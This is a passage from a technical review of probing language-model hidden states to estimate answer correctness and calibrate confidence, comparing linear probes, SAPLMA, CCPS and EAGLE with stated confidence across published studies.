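All answers to one question must go into the same set. The model's hidden states for these answers are similar, and the answers often have the same label, because models tend to get a given question mostly right or mostly wrong. If eight answers to a question go into the training set and two into the test set, a probe can predict the labels of those two well just by recognising the question, which doesn't help it on new questions.

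The same applies to questions that share a document. One of Wang's datasets has 1,138 questions about 278 documents, and splitting it by question instead of by document inflated AUROC by up to 0.03.

Leakage between the other sets is also harmful. If validation questions resemble training questions, the validation results favour a weak penalty, because memorising the training questions helps on the validation questions too. If calibration questions resemble training questions, the scores look more accurate than they will be in use, so recalibration corrects them too little. The simplest safeguard is to assign each document, or each question if there are no documents, to a single set before generating any answers, and to keep reworded duplicates of a question in the same set.

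When labels are scarce, cross-validation makes fuller use of them. Wang divided the documents into five groups, trained a probe on four and scored the answers in the fifth, and repeated this until every answer had a score from a probe that had not seen its document. Error bars should also account for the grouping of answers by document, because ten answers to one question carry less information than answers to ten questions. Wang therefore computed intervals by resampling whole documents.

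### Which token to read

A model computes a hidden state for every token, but the probe needs one vector per answer. Xi and colleagues compared seven ways to get this vector, including using the first or last token of the answer, the mean over the answer's tokens, and the last token before the answer. Their prompt made the model reason first and then write a fixed marker, a line break and the answer, so the last token before the answer was always the line break. This position was the only one that gave stable results across models, datasets and temperatures, and its results were always close to the best.

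One likely advantage is that the token is always the same, so differences between hidden states reflect the question and the reasoning rather than the word being read. The disadvantage is that the model has not yet picked its answer, so if it could continue the same reasoning with either "York" or "Glasgow", both would get the same score.

Wang instead averaged the hidden states over all the tokens the model generated, including its written reasoning:

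$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t$$

The average requires no fixed answer format. It includes the answer itself and every step of a calculation, any of which may contain the error. Over all answers, a probe that read the average had an AUROC 0.06 to 0.10 higher than one that read only the last token of the prompt.

The two studies do not show whether the last token before the answer or the mean over tokens works better. Wang did not test the last token before the answer, and Xi and colleagues averaged only over the tokens of short answers, not over the reasoning. A sensible first choice is the last token before the answer for short factual answers in a fixed format, and the mean for worked calculations. Comparing the two on validation data can settle the choice.

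### Which layer to read

A layer a little past the halfway point is a good place to start. Xi and colleagues used validation data to select layer 24 of 40 for Qwen3-14B (60% of the way through) and layer 20 of 34 for Ministral-3-8B (59%). Wang fixed the layer at two-thirds of the depth in advance and then checked the others. Two-thirds was the best depth for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer was about halfway, but using the two-thirds layer lowered AUROC by only 0.013.

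Early layers mostly represent the words themselves. In Wang's data, AUROC rose from 0.67–0.70 at the input to 0.76–0.79 at two-thirds of the depth, then levelled off. The final layers prepare to predict the next token. In tests on other datasets, Xi and colleagues found that probes on layers close to the output had overfitted more easily.

Other studies found that later layers work better. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the first token of the answer in six models and found that AUROC increased with depth. The best layer can also depend on the text. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) got the best results from layers 16 to 20 of 32 on template sentences, but from layer 28 and the final layer on sentences a model wrote.

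Every layer is therefore worth trying on the validation set. This takes little extra compute because one pass through the model produces all the hidden states. Wang saved them by running the model once more over each prompt and its finished answer. In these models a hidden state depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the second pass gives the same values as the original one. For Qwen3-14B, one token's hidden states at all 40 layers take about 0.4 megabytes at two bytes per number, so saving one token per answer takes about 4 gigabytes for 10,000 answers.

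Small differences in score between layers are not worth optimizing for. For each of the two models Xi and colleagues studied, 40 combinations of layer, penalty and type of hidden state had validation Brier scores within 0.005 of the best.

### Fitting the classifier

The probe multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

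$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the log loss over $n$ labelled answers plus an L2 penalty, which grows with the squared size of the weights:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[-y_i\log p_i - (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Software libraries often use $C$ instead of $\lambda$. The two are inversely related, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty. Because the penalty treats all weights alike, researchers usually rescale each number in the hidden state to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training the probe. The means and standard deviations must come from the training set alone, as in Wang's study.

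A nonlinear classifier can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures, but it can fit noise more easily. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, while a small neural network of the kind described below has about 1.1 million. With 10,000 labels for training, that is more than 100 parameters per label.

Published results give little reason to start with a nonlinear classifier. Liu and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on about 5,200 trivia answers per model and got AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.77. Xi and colleagues' linear probes exceeded 0.9 on questions from the same trivia collection. The models, token positions and numbers of labels differed, so the gap does not show that linear probes are better in general. A linear probe is also quick to fit, so it is a useful baseline for more complex classifiers.

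### How too few examples make a probe overconfident

Hidden states have so many dimensions that a probe can fit its training labels perfectly without learning anything. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 5,121 points labeled right or wrong, however the labels are assigned, unless the points line up in some special way. If the labels are random, perfect separation remains likely up to about 10,240 points. Xi and colleagues trained on 9,987 answers, so without a penalty their probe could almost certainly have fitted random labels perfectly.

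Once a boundary separates the right training answers from the wrong ones, scaling up $w$ and $b$ together always reduces the log loss. Suppose a right answer has $w \cdot h + b = 1$, which gives a score of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Doubling $w$ and $b$ raises the score to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. Multiplying the original values by ten gives a score of 0.99995 and a loss near zero. Without a penalty on large weights, training therefore pushes every score towards 0 or 1.

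On new questions, the probe's scores remain close to 0 or 1, but some wrong answers get high scores and some right answers get low ones. The probe may still rank answers fairly well, but answers it scores at 0.99 might be right only 85% of the time.

The penalty prevents this by keeping the weights small. For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues tried values of $C$ from 0.0025 to 5 and selected 0.005, close to the strongest penalty in that range. The resulting probe had an ECE of only 0.015 on new trivia questions. They excluded values of 5 and above because fitting did not converge, which often happens when the weights can keep growing. For Ministral-3-8B, they selected a much weaker penalty, with $C$ at 1.0, so $C$ has to be chosen separately for each model. Too strong a penalty causes the opposite problem by pulling every score towards the base rate.

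When a probe's score has to serve as a probability, log loss or the Brier score is a better criterion for choosing the probe's settings than AUROC, which doesn't measure whether scores are too extreme. *LUMOS* (2026) chooses a probe's layer by AUROC on held-out data, which suits its purpose of picking the highest-scoring option in a multiple-choice question.

### Correcting a class-balanced probe for the base rate

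Class-balanced training gives right and wrong answers equal total weight, regardless of how many there are of each. Many software libraries offer it as an option, and Wang used it. It keeps the more common label from dominating training, but it also makes the probe estimate confidence as if the model were right half the time.

Bayes' rule gives the correction. Odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, the odds that an answer with hidden state $h$ is right are

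$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid h)}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid h)} = \frac{\Pr(h\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(h\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{a}{1-a}$$

With equal class weights, the last factor is 1 during training, so the odds from the probe estimate only the ratio in the middle. The true odds are therefore

$$\text{true odds} = \text{probe odds}\times\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose a balanced probe gives an answer a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Qwen3-8B was right on about 70% of Wang's main set of questions. At that accuracy, the odds become $4 \times 0.7/0.3 = 9.33$, and the corrected probability is $9.33/10.33 = 0.90$. Qwen3-14B was right on about 7% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that Xi and colleagues used. At that accuracy, the odds become $4 \times 0.07/0.93 = 0.30$ and the corrected probability is 0.23, so an answer with the same score is probably wrong.

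| Score from a balanced probe | Corrected at 70% accuracy | Corrected at 7% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.88 |

The correction adds $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ to the probe's constant $b$, which raises $b$ by 0.85 at 70% accuracy and lowers it by 2.59 at 7%. Wang reported only measures of ranking, which this shift doesn't change. Training without class weights, as Xi and colleagues did, gives probabilities directly.

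Even an unweighted probe has a base rate built in, namely that of its training answers. If accuracy was $a_0$ in training and is $a_1$ in use, the correction becomes

$$\text{true odds} = \text{probe odds}\times\frac{a_1/(1-a_1)}{a_0/(1-a_0)}$$

In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B was right on 67.8% of the training questions but only 34.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. Given this drop in accuracy, the formula lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.50.

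The formula assumes that only the proportions of right and wrong answers have changed, and that the distribution of probe scores within each group has stayed the same. New kinds of question often break this assumption, as a later section explains. The correction also requires an estimate of the model's accuracy in use. Grading 200 randomly chosen answers gives an estimate with a standard error of about three percentage points when accuracy is near 70%.

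### Recalibrating and testing

The slope in Platt scaling can correct scores that are too extreme, and the intercept can correct a wrong base rate. If the model is as accurate on the calibration set as on the questions where the probe will be used, a separate base-rate correction is unnecessary.

Fitting the calibration curve requires answers that were not used to train the probe. A probe that has memorised its training labels looks well calibrated on those answers, because the ones it scores near 1 are right, so a curve fitted to them would barely change its scores. Answers used to choose the layer and penalty are less of a problem, but they still make the probe look slightly better than it is. Because the curve has only two parameters, a few hundred held-out labels are enough to fit it fairly well.

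The calibration set must also resemble the questions the probe will be used on. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' data, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 84.4% of the validation questions, compared with 67.8% of the training questions and 64.4% of those in MMLU, the main test. Recalibrating a probe on that validation set would have raised its scores, when they needed to be slightly lower for the test questions.

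The test set should be large, because a small one makes ECE look worse than it is. Xi and colleagues' ECE of 0.015 came from about 10,000 answers. When they drew ten random samples of 500 from the same answers, ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053, while AUROC and the Brier score varied less. When a bin holds few answers, confidence and accuracy differ by chance, and these differences don't cancel out because ECE adds up their absolute values.

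### Designs beyond a linear probe

Some methods use a larger classifier, and others measure something different from a single hidden state. For a model with hidden states of 5,120 numbers, the main designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it reads | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One hidden state | 5,121 |
| SAPLMA | One hidden state | About 1.35 million |
| CCPS, multiple-choice version | How the output changes when the final hidden state is disturbed | 9,542 |
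| EAGLE | A self-rating, decoded from several layers | None |

#### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA ("statement accuracy prediction based on language model activations") in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). SAPLMA is a neural network with three hidden layers, of 256, 128 and 64 units. It reads the language model's hidden state at the last token of a sentence and predicts whether the sentence is true. The training sentences covered six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they made the false sentences by randomly swapping a fact in a true one. To test whether the classifier generalized across topics, they trained it on five and tested it on the sixth.

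Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same results. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy averaged 83% at layer 16 and 73% at the final layer. They also criticised the data, because many of the false sentences, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", are errors a language model is unlikely to make.

Sentences written by a model were harder to classify. On 245 sentences from OPT-6.7B, the classifier's best AUROC was 0.77. The final-layer version labelled only 64% of them correctly with a cutoff of 0.5, and 73% with cutoffs tuned on held-out sentences. The tuned cutoffs averaged 0.89. The classifier gave false sentences high scores, so even a score of 0.8 was a sign that the sentence was probably false. This is a strong reason to train and calibrate on the model's own answers.

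SAPLMA is still a standard method. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trains it on equal numbers of true and false statements, so its raw scores also reflect a 50% base rate of true statements. *LUMOS* adapts SAPLMA to multiple-choice questions by joining the question to each of the four options, scoring each combination and choosing the option with the highest score.

#### CCPS

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a different idea, that a model's choice of words should be harder to overturn when its answer is right. Their method, CCPS, named after the title of their paper, works on the final hidden state $H$ behind each answer token $t$. It first finds the direction in which a small change to $H$ lowers the probability of that token fastest:

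$$d = \frac{\nabla_H\,[-\log P(t \mid H)]}{\lVert\nabla_H\,[-\log P(t \mid H)]\rVert}$$

It then moves the hidden state along this direction in five steps,

$$H_s = H + \epsilon_s d, \qquad \epsilon_s = 4, 8, 12, 16, 20$$

and computes new token probabilities after each. Only the model's output layer has to run again, since the earlier layers do not change.

For each token, the software records 75 features, including the token's original probability, how widely probability was spread over alternatives, how far the hidden state had to move before another token became the most probable, and how much the probabilities changed during that movement. A small network turns these features into a confidence score. It is trained first to separate right and wrong answers in an intermediate representation, then to predict the correctness labels. For longer answers, another version of the network combines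 the features of successive tokens.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using MMLU in multiple-choice and open-ended form and MMLU-Pro. Compared with the strongest earlier method, CCPS cut ECE by about 55% and the Brier score by 21% on average, and it raised AUROC by six percentage points. Its ECE on MMLU-Pro was between 0.042 and 0.046 for all four models, even though the models were right far less often there than on the training questions. Its advantage was smaller on open-ended questions. For the two smallest models, fine-tuning the model to judge its own answers gave a higher AUROC than CCPS.

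These results do not show that CCPS beats a well-trained ordinary probe. The three versions of SAPLMA in the comparison did no better than guessing on multiple-choice MMLU, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51. Hidden states do contain a usable signal on that test, since Liu and colleagues' random forests reached AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.74. Liu and colleagues trained on MMLU questions and used mostly different models, which may explain part of the gap. But the SAPLMA baselines scored at chance on all four models, which suggests that they had not trained properly.

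It is also unclear how much the disturbances contribute. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the spread of the original token probabilities, which can be computed without any disturbance, was consistently among the most important features. Several features from the disturbed states also ranked near the top, including the distance needed to change the chosen token.

#### EAGLE

EAGLE combines a confidence prompt with hidden states. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, show the model its own answer and ask for a rating from 0 to 9. They do not use the digit the model would write. Instead, they take the hidden state at that point in each of the last $k$ layers, convert it to token logits with the model's own output layer and average the logits over the layers. A softmax over the ten digits then gives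 each digit $s$ a probability $\pi_s$, and the confidence is the expected rating, which dividing by 9 puts on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$c = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{s=0}^{9} s\,\pi_s$$

If the digits 9, 8 and 5 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected rating is 7.9 and the confidence is 0.88. Taking only the most probable digit would give a confidence of 1.

EAGLE does not train a classifier, although Xiao and colleagues used labelled questions to tune its settings. Unlike most linear probes, it works best with the final layers. This is probably because it relies on the model's own output layer, which is designed to take the last hidden state as input, whereas a probe learns separate weights for whichever layer it uses.

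On trivia with Llama 3 8B, using the top digit at the final layer gave an ECE of 0.279. Combining the expected rating with averaging over layers reduced it to 0.017. The expected rating alone, at the final layer, gave 0.188, and averaging over layers alone, with the top digit, gave 0.283. The reduction was smaller for Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.316 to 0.221.

EAGLE improved calibration much more than ranking. On the same trivia questions, its AUROC for Llama 3 8B was 0.615, compared with 0.606 for P(True). On MMLU, its ECE for the same model was 0.004 but its AUROC was 0.551, so the scores were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. Averaging over layers probably makes the digit probabilities less extreme, which a fitted temperature might also do.

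## How probes and prompted confidence compare on the same answers

Probes usually beat prompted confidence when researchers test both, but the size of the lead depends on the metric and the questions. In an early systematic comparison, Mahaut and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. They measured only how well each method ranked right items above wrong ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of accepted items that are right, and recall is the share of all right items that are accepted. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for acceptance changes.

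Trained probes were the most reliable method, both for judging true and false statements and for predicting which questions a model could answer. In models tuned to follow instructions, stated confidence and self-consistency were workable substitutes. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on about 54,000 labelled statements or 11,000 labelled questions, while the other methods used no labels. AUPRC doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so the results don't show whether a probe score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% probability.

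### Calibration on factual questions

Xi and colleagues measured calibration directly, on two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B each answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual benchmarks, ten times per question, and stated a confidence from 1 to 100 with their answers. The probe was the linear one described above, which reads the hidden state just before the answer. Its training labels came from about 10,000 questions in TriviaQA, so the other three benchmarks were new to it. For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

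| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | about 0.63 | 0.704 |

Ministral-3-8B showed the same pattern, with an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.247 for stated confidence and 0.023 for the probe. For both models, the probe had the better ECE, AUROC and Brier score on every benchmark.

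Stated confidence did badly because it changed too little with difficulty. Judging from the ECE figures, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence averaged about 0.9 on TriviaQA and about 0.7 on SimpleQA, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 7%. The probe's scores fell much further on the harder questions, even though it was trained on answers that were mostly right.

The probe had a better (lower) Brier score than stated confidence on both datasets. On TriviaQA, the probe scored 0.081 and stated confidence scored 0.184. About half of that difference was in reliability (how closely confidence matches accuracy), the only part that recalibration can fix. The rest was in resolution (how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones). On EntityQuestions, the probe scored 0.097 and stated confidence scored 0.455, and more than four-fifths of the difference was in reliability.

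On SimpleQA, giving every answer a confidence of 0.066 would produce a Brier score of 0.062, better than the probe's 0.076. The probe still did well to come that close, because nobody would know the right constant before grading some answers. But its low ECE on SimpleQA mostly reflects low scores for nearly every answer, and it was only modestly good at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Three features of the comparison favour the probe or make its numbers look more precise than they are:

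- Qwen3-14B gave no usable confidence for 28% of its NQ-open answers and 15% of its SimpleQA answers. The stated figures leave these answers out, while the probe scored all of them.
- The very lowest ECEs owe something to luck. Among the 40 probe configurations that were nearly tied in validation, the worst had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, compared with 0.014 for the chosen one. Even 0.079 is far below the 0.529 for stated confidence.
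- The probe had thousands of correctness labels and stated confidence had none. The next section compares probes with output signals that get the same labels.

The gap was smaller on multiple-choice questions. Xi and colleagues trained a new probe on Qwen3-14B's answers to MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with the answer options shuffled. The probe had an ECE of 0.030 and an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.085 and 0.729 for stated confidence. The model stated a confidence of about 0.9 for almost every answer, which adds little to ECE when most answers are right.

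When the options were shuffled, the model sometimes chose the same wrong answer in all four orders. The probe gave these answers an average score of 0.67, and the other estimates ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. Every method tried therefore scored these repeated mistakes much like correct answers, which the overall averages don't show.

### Little help in choosing an answer

The gap between overall and within-question AUROC on TriviaQA also appears on the other benchmarks. The probe's within-question AUROC, averaged over all four benchmarks, was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Ranking the answers to a question by how often each appeared among the samples worked just as well.

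This makes the probe poor at picking the best of several answers. With 32 answers per question, choosing the one with the highest probe score beat a majority vote in three of the eight combinations of model and benchmark and lost in the other five. Most margins were about one percentage point or less. The largest was on NQ-open, where Qwen3-14B got 45.8% of questions right with the probe and 49.2% with the vote. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 69.5% of those questions, so a better selector could have scored much higher.

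This weakness may arise partly because the probe is applied before the answer. The weakness matters less to someone deciding whether to accept a single answer. Xi and colleagues therefore used the probe as a source of confidence and trained models to output its scores themselves.

### How ranking can tie while calibration differs

On trivia, the probe was better at both ranking and calibration, which makes it hard to see that the two are separate. Forecasting shows the difference more clearly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to predict real events. The model read a question and a set of news articles, reasoned, and gave a short answer with a probability.

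Their probe combined the hidden states of many tokens instead of reading one. If $X$ is a matrix with one row for each of $N$ tokens, and $L$ and $R$ are trained matrices that reduce each hidden state to $k$ numbers, the probe computes

$$\phi(X) = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR)$$

and applies a linear classifier to the resulting $k \times k$ table. The table records which features of the hidden states tend to occur together across the text, which a simple average would lose.

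On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the stated probability had nearly identical AUROCs, 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. The stated probabilities were close to accurate below 0.5 but too high above it. Forecasts stated at about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

Calibration can improve here without changing the ranking, as in the earlier example of Platt scaling. Lowering 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 would correct both groups of forecasts and keep them in the same order. A probe could make this kind of correction without using any information beyond the stated probability.

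A probe learns its scale during training. If it gives a score of 0.93 to answers that are right only 70% of the time, log loss penalises the score and training moves it towards 0.70. Prompting provides no such feedback. But reading hidden states doesn't guarantee a good scale. Sarfati and colleagues also tried probes that learned which tokens to weight most heavily, and these ranked forecasts about as well but remained overconfident.

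Two scores with equal AUROCs may still rank answers differently, and each may catch errors that the other misses. But when the AUROCs tie, we have less reason to think the probe uses better information, and a fitted correction to the stated probability may be enough. On TriviaQA, by contrast, no rescaling of stated confidence could have raised its AUROC from 0.825 to the probe's 0.948.

For two general-purpose models that Sarfati and colleagues tested on the same kind of question, the probe did better than the stated probability instead of tying with it. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's ECE was 0.054 and the stated probability's was 0.287, with AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.669. For GLM-4.5-Air, the ECEs were 0.102 and 0.255, and the AUROCs 0.783 and 0.691. In some of these forecasts, the text that the probe read already contained the answer or a probability. When those forecasts were excluded, the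 probe kept a clear lead in ranking for GLM-4.5-Air, but its lead for GLM-4.7-Flash shrank to 0.055, with a confidence interval that just included zero, so the probe's advantage in calibration is a safer conclusion than its advantage in ranking.

Stated confidence can also have a lower calibration error than a probe. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a method that rewards calibrated stated confidence, then tested it on 580 answers to competition mathematics problems. The probe ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929, followed by token probabilities at 0.865. But after recalibration, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 compared with 0.143.

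### Long reasoning in medicine, law and finance

The results so far come from short factual answers, forecasts and mathematics. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind CCPS, describes a broader and harder test. The group collected 347,496 answers with written reasoning from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained the estimators on 10,000 questions from ten datasets, then tested them on about 52,000 questions from six datasets not used in training, which covered medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning.

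Most of the estimators split the reasoning into chunks, such as a first attempt followed by a check. PHSV, an earlier method, applies a small neural network to the hidden state of one chunk at a time and stops at the first chunk whose score passes a threshold. Other designs feed the hidden states of all the chunks into a larger network, and some treat the chunks as linked points in a graph. A third group, based on a text encoder called ETTIN, uses only the written reasoning. The figures below are averages over datasets and models.

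| Method | Input | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's reply | 0.279 | 0.603 |
| PHSV | Hidden states, chunk by chunk | 0.197 | 0.598 |
| Graph network with the lowest ECE | Hidden states of all chunks | 0.150 | 0.653 |
| Graph network with the highest AUROC | Hidden states of all chunks | 0.154 | 0.659 |
| ETTIN | Written reasoning | 0.160 | 0.672 |
| ETTIN-HGA | Written reasoning, with chunks marked | 0.148 | 0.670 |

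ETTIN ranked answers best, and ETTIN-HGA, a version with an extra layer that represents the chunks, was best calibrated, with the lowest ECE. ETTIN-HGA's AUROC was only 0.002 below ETTIN's, while a method's AUROC typically varied by 0.03 or 0.04 from model to model. These two rows therefore give little support for the persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration that Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe.

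Stated confidence was again the worst calibrated, but it had the highest AUPRC of all the methods, at 0.696. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest that it is good at identifying some of the right answers, so it could still be useful when it is high.

The trained methods did far worse than Xi and colleagues' probe did on trivia. An AUROC of 0.67 is weak, and an ECE of 0.15 is ten times the probe's figure on TriviaQA. The comparison isn't direct, because the main results don't include a linear probe on the token before the answer. The gap is probably due in part to the shift to new datasets and to questions where the error lies somewhere in a long argument. More complex networks didn't reliably help, and a graph network with detailed information about the links between chunks did no better than a simple one.

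MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, was exceptionally hard for these estimators. Plots of accuracy against confidence were nearly flat for almost every method, so answers with high scores were hardly more likely to be right than answers with low ones, and recalibration couldn't fix that. The training data included 1,000 questions from another medical exam, so a complete lack of medical examples can't be the reason.

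The benchmark has limitations. It used a small language model, GPT-5-nano, to grade the open-ended answers, and it excluded about 6.5% of the outputs, mainly because generation had failed. It also left out self-consistency, because sampling long reasoning many times takes a lot of compute.

### Detecting an error without predicting a wrong answer

A probe can detect clear evidence of an error and still be useless as a confidence estimate. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. The planted errors included multiplying the correct value by ten and adding one to it. They trained a linear probe to distinguish contexts with a planted error from clean ones.

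The probe did this almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. It also detected kinds of error absent from its training data, with AUROCs above 0.91. But when Goel and colleagues used the same score to predict which planted errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, the AUROC was 0.47 to 0.53, about chance level.

The training labels explain much of this result. Every context with a planted error had the same label, whether or not the model recovered from the error, so training did not teach the probe to separate the two outcomes. A probe trained on whether the final answer was right might have done better, but Goel and colleagues did not report one. The failure figures are also likely to be noisy, because the models solved only 13% to 31% of the clean problems, which left few right answers that a planted error could turn wrong.

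Asking the models for their confidence was no better. They gave almost only the lowest and highest ratings, and their answers were wrong about equally often with either. When the software made the model redo the step containing the planted error, the probe raised an alarm on 32% to 39% of problems instead of 96% to 100%, but accuracy did not improve.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

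Probes are better calibrated than stated confidence because they learn their scale from graded answers. It is harder to explain why they also rank answers better. If the hidden state contains information about whether an answer is right, the model could in principle use it when stating a confidence.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the geometry of the hidden states. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on four datasets. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem without mentioning confidence. A second asked the model how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to try. A linear probe on the hidden states from the first prompt predicted how often the model got the question right over 50 attempts. Another linear probe, on the hidden states from the second prompt,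 predicted the model's stated confidence.

Each probe has a vector of weights, $w_a$ for accuracy and $w_c$ for stated confidence. The cosine between them measures how far they point the same way:

$$\cos(w_a, w_c) = \frac{w_a \cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, although both probes predicted their targets fairly well. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating confidence.

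A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. Two scores can also be strongly correlated even when their weight vectors are at right angles, because the correlation depends on how the numbers in the hidden state vary together:

$$\text{Cov}(w_a \cdot h,\; w_c \cdot h) = w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_c$$

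Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers with a correlation of 0.9. A probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of zero, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9.

Miao and Ungar addressed this problem by finding ten directions for each target instead of one. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power when they removed the ten accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% when they removed the ten confidence directions. The two sets of directions were about as far apart as random ones, but the most closely related combinations had correlations of up to 0.40. So the two signals are largely separate in this model, with some overlap.

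They also found that one direction in the hidden states affects the confidence the model states. When they added a multiple of this direction while Llama 3.1 8B rated its confidence on mathematics problems, the average rating moved from 45% to either 18% or 86%, depending on the multiple's sign. Choosing the multiple for each question from the accuracy probe's prediction cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037. This suggests that the accuracy signal is good enough to improve the stated confidence, but it doesn't show why the model fails to use that signal on its own.

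When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63, compared with up to 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating. Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning that interferes with the confidence signal. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning. Solving the problem therefore could not have caused the change, though the instruction to solve it may have.

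The evidence comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The ratings, like P(IK), are also about whether the model could solve a question rather than whether a particular answer was right.

### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

Stated confidence may only partly reflect accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that the rest reflects how committed the model is to its answer. In the experiment, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. In a later prompt, it saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a user or to reply "I don't know". The first prompt did not mention this choice.

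Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence scale. Token probabilities showed no such gap on average. The pattern held for four ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, and for four reasoning models.

A gap of this size can arise even when stated confidence is an ideal estimate of accuracy. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model withholds every answer below 0.5. Confidence then predicts the choice perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Right answers have confidences with density $2p$ and wrong answers have density $2(1-p)$, so the AUROC for correctness is

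$$\int_0^1 2p\left(\int_0^p 2(1-q)\,dq\right)dp = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

The gap is 0.17, simply because some answers with a confidence of 0.7 are wrong while none of them fall below the threshold.

Kumaran recognised this problem and ran a second test on the four ordinary models, removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. Stated confidence therefore contains a component that affects behaviour but has little to do with whether the answer is right.

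It is still unclear what that component is. A model might overrate an answer both times it considers it, which would raise its stated confidence and its willingness to show the answer without making the answer more likely to be right. Kumaran's test would not distinguish this error from a separate commitment signal. The test is also less informative for reasoning models, whose token probabilities often ranked answers worse than their stated confidence did.

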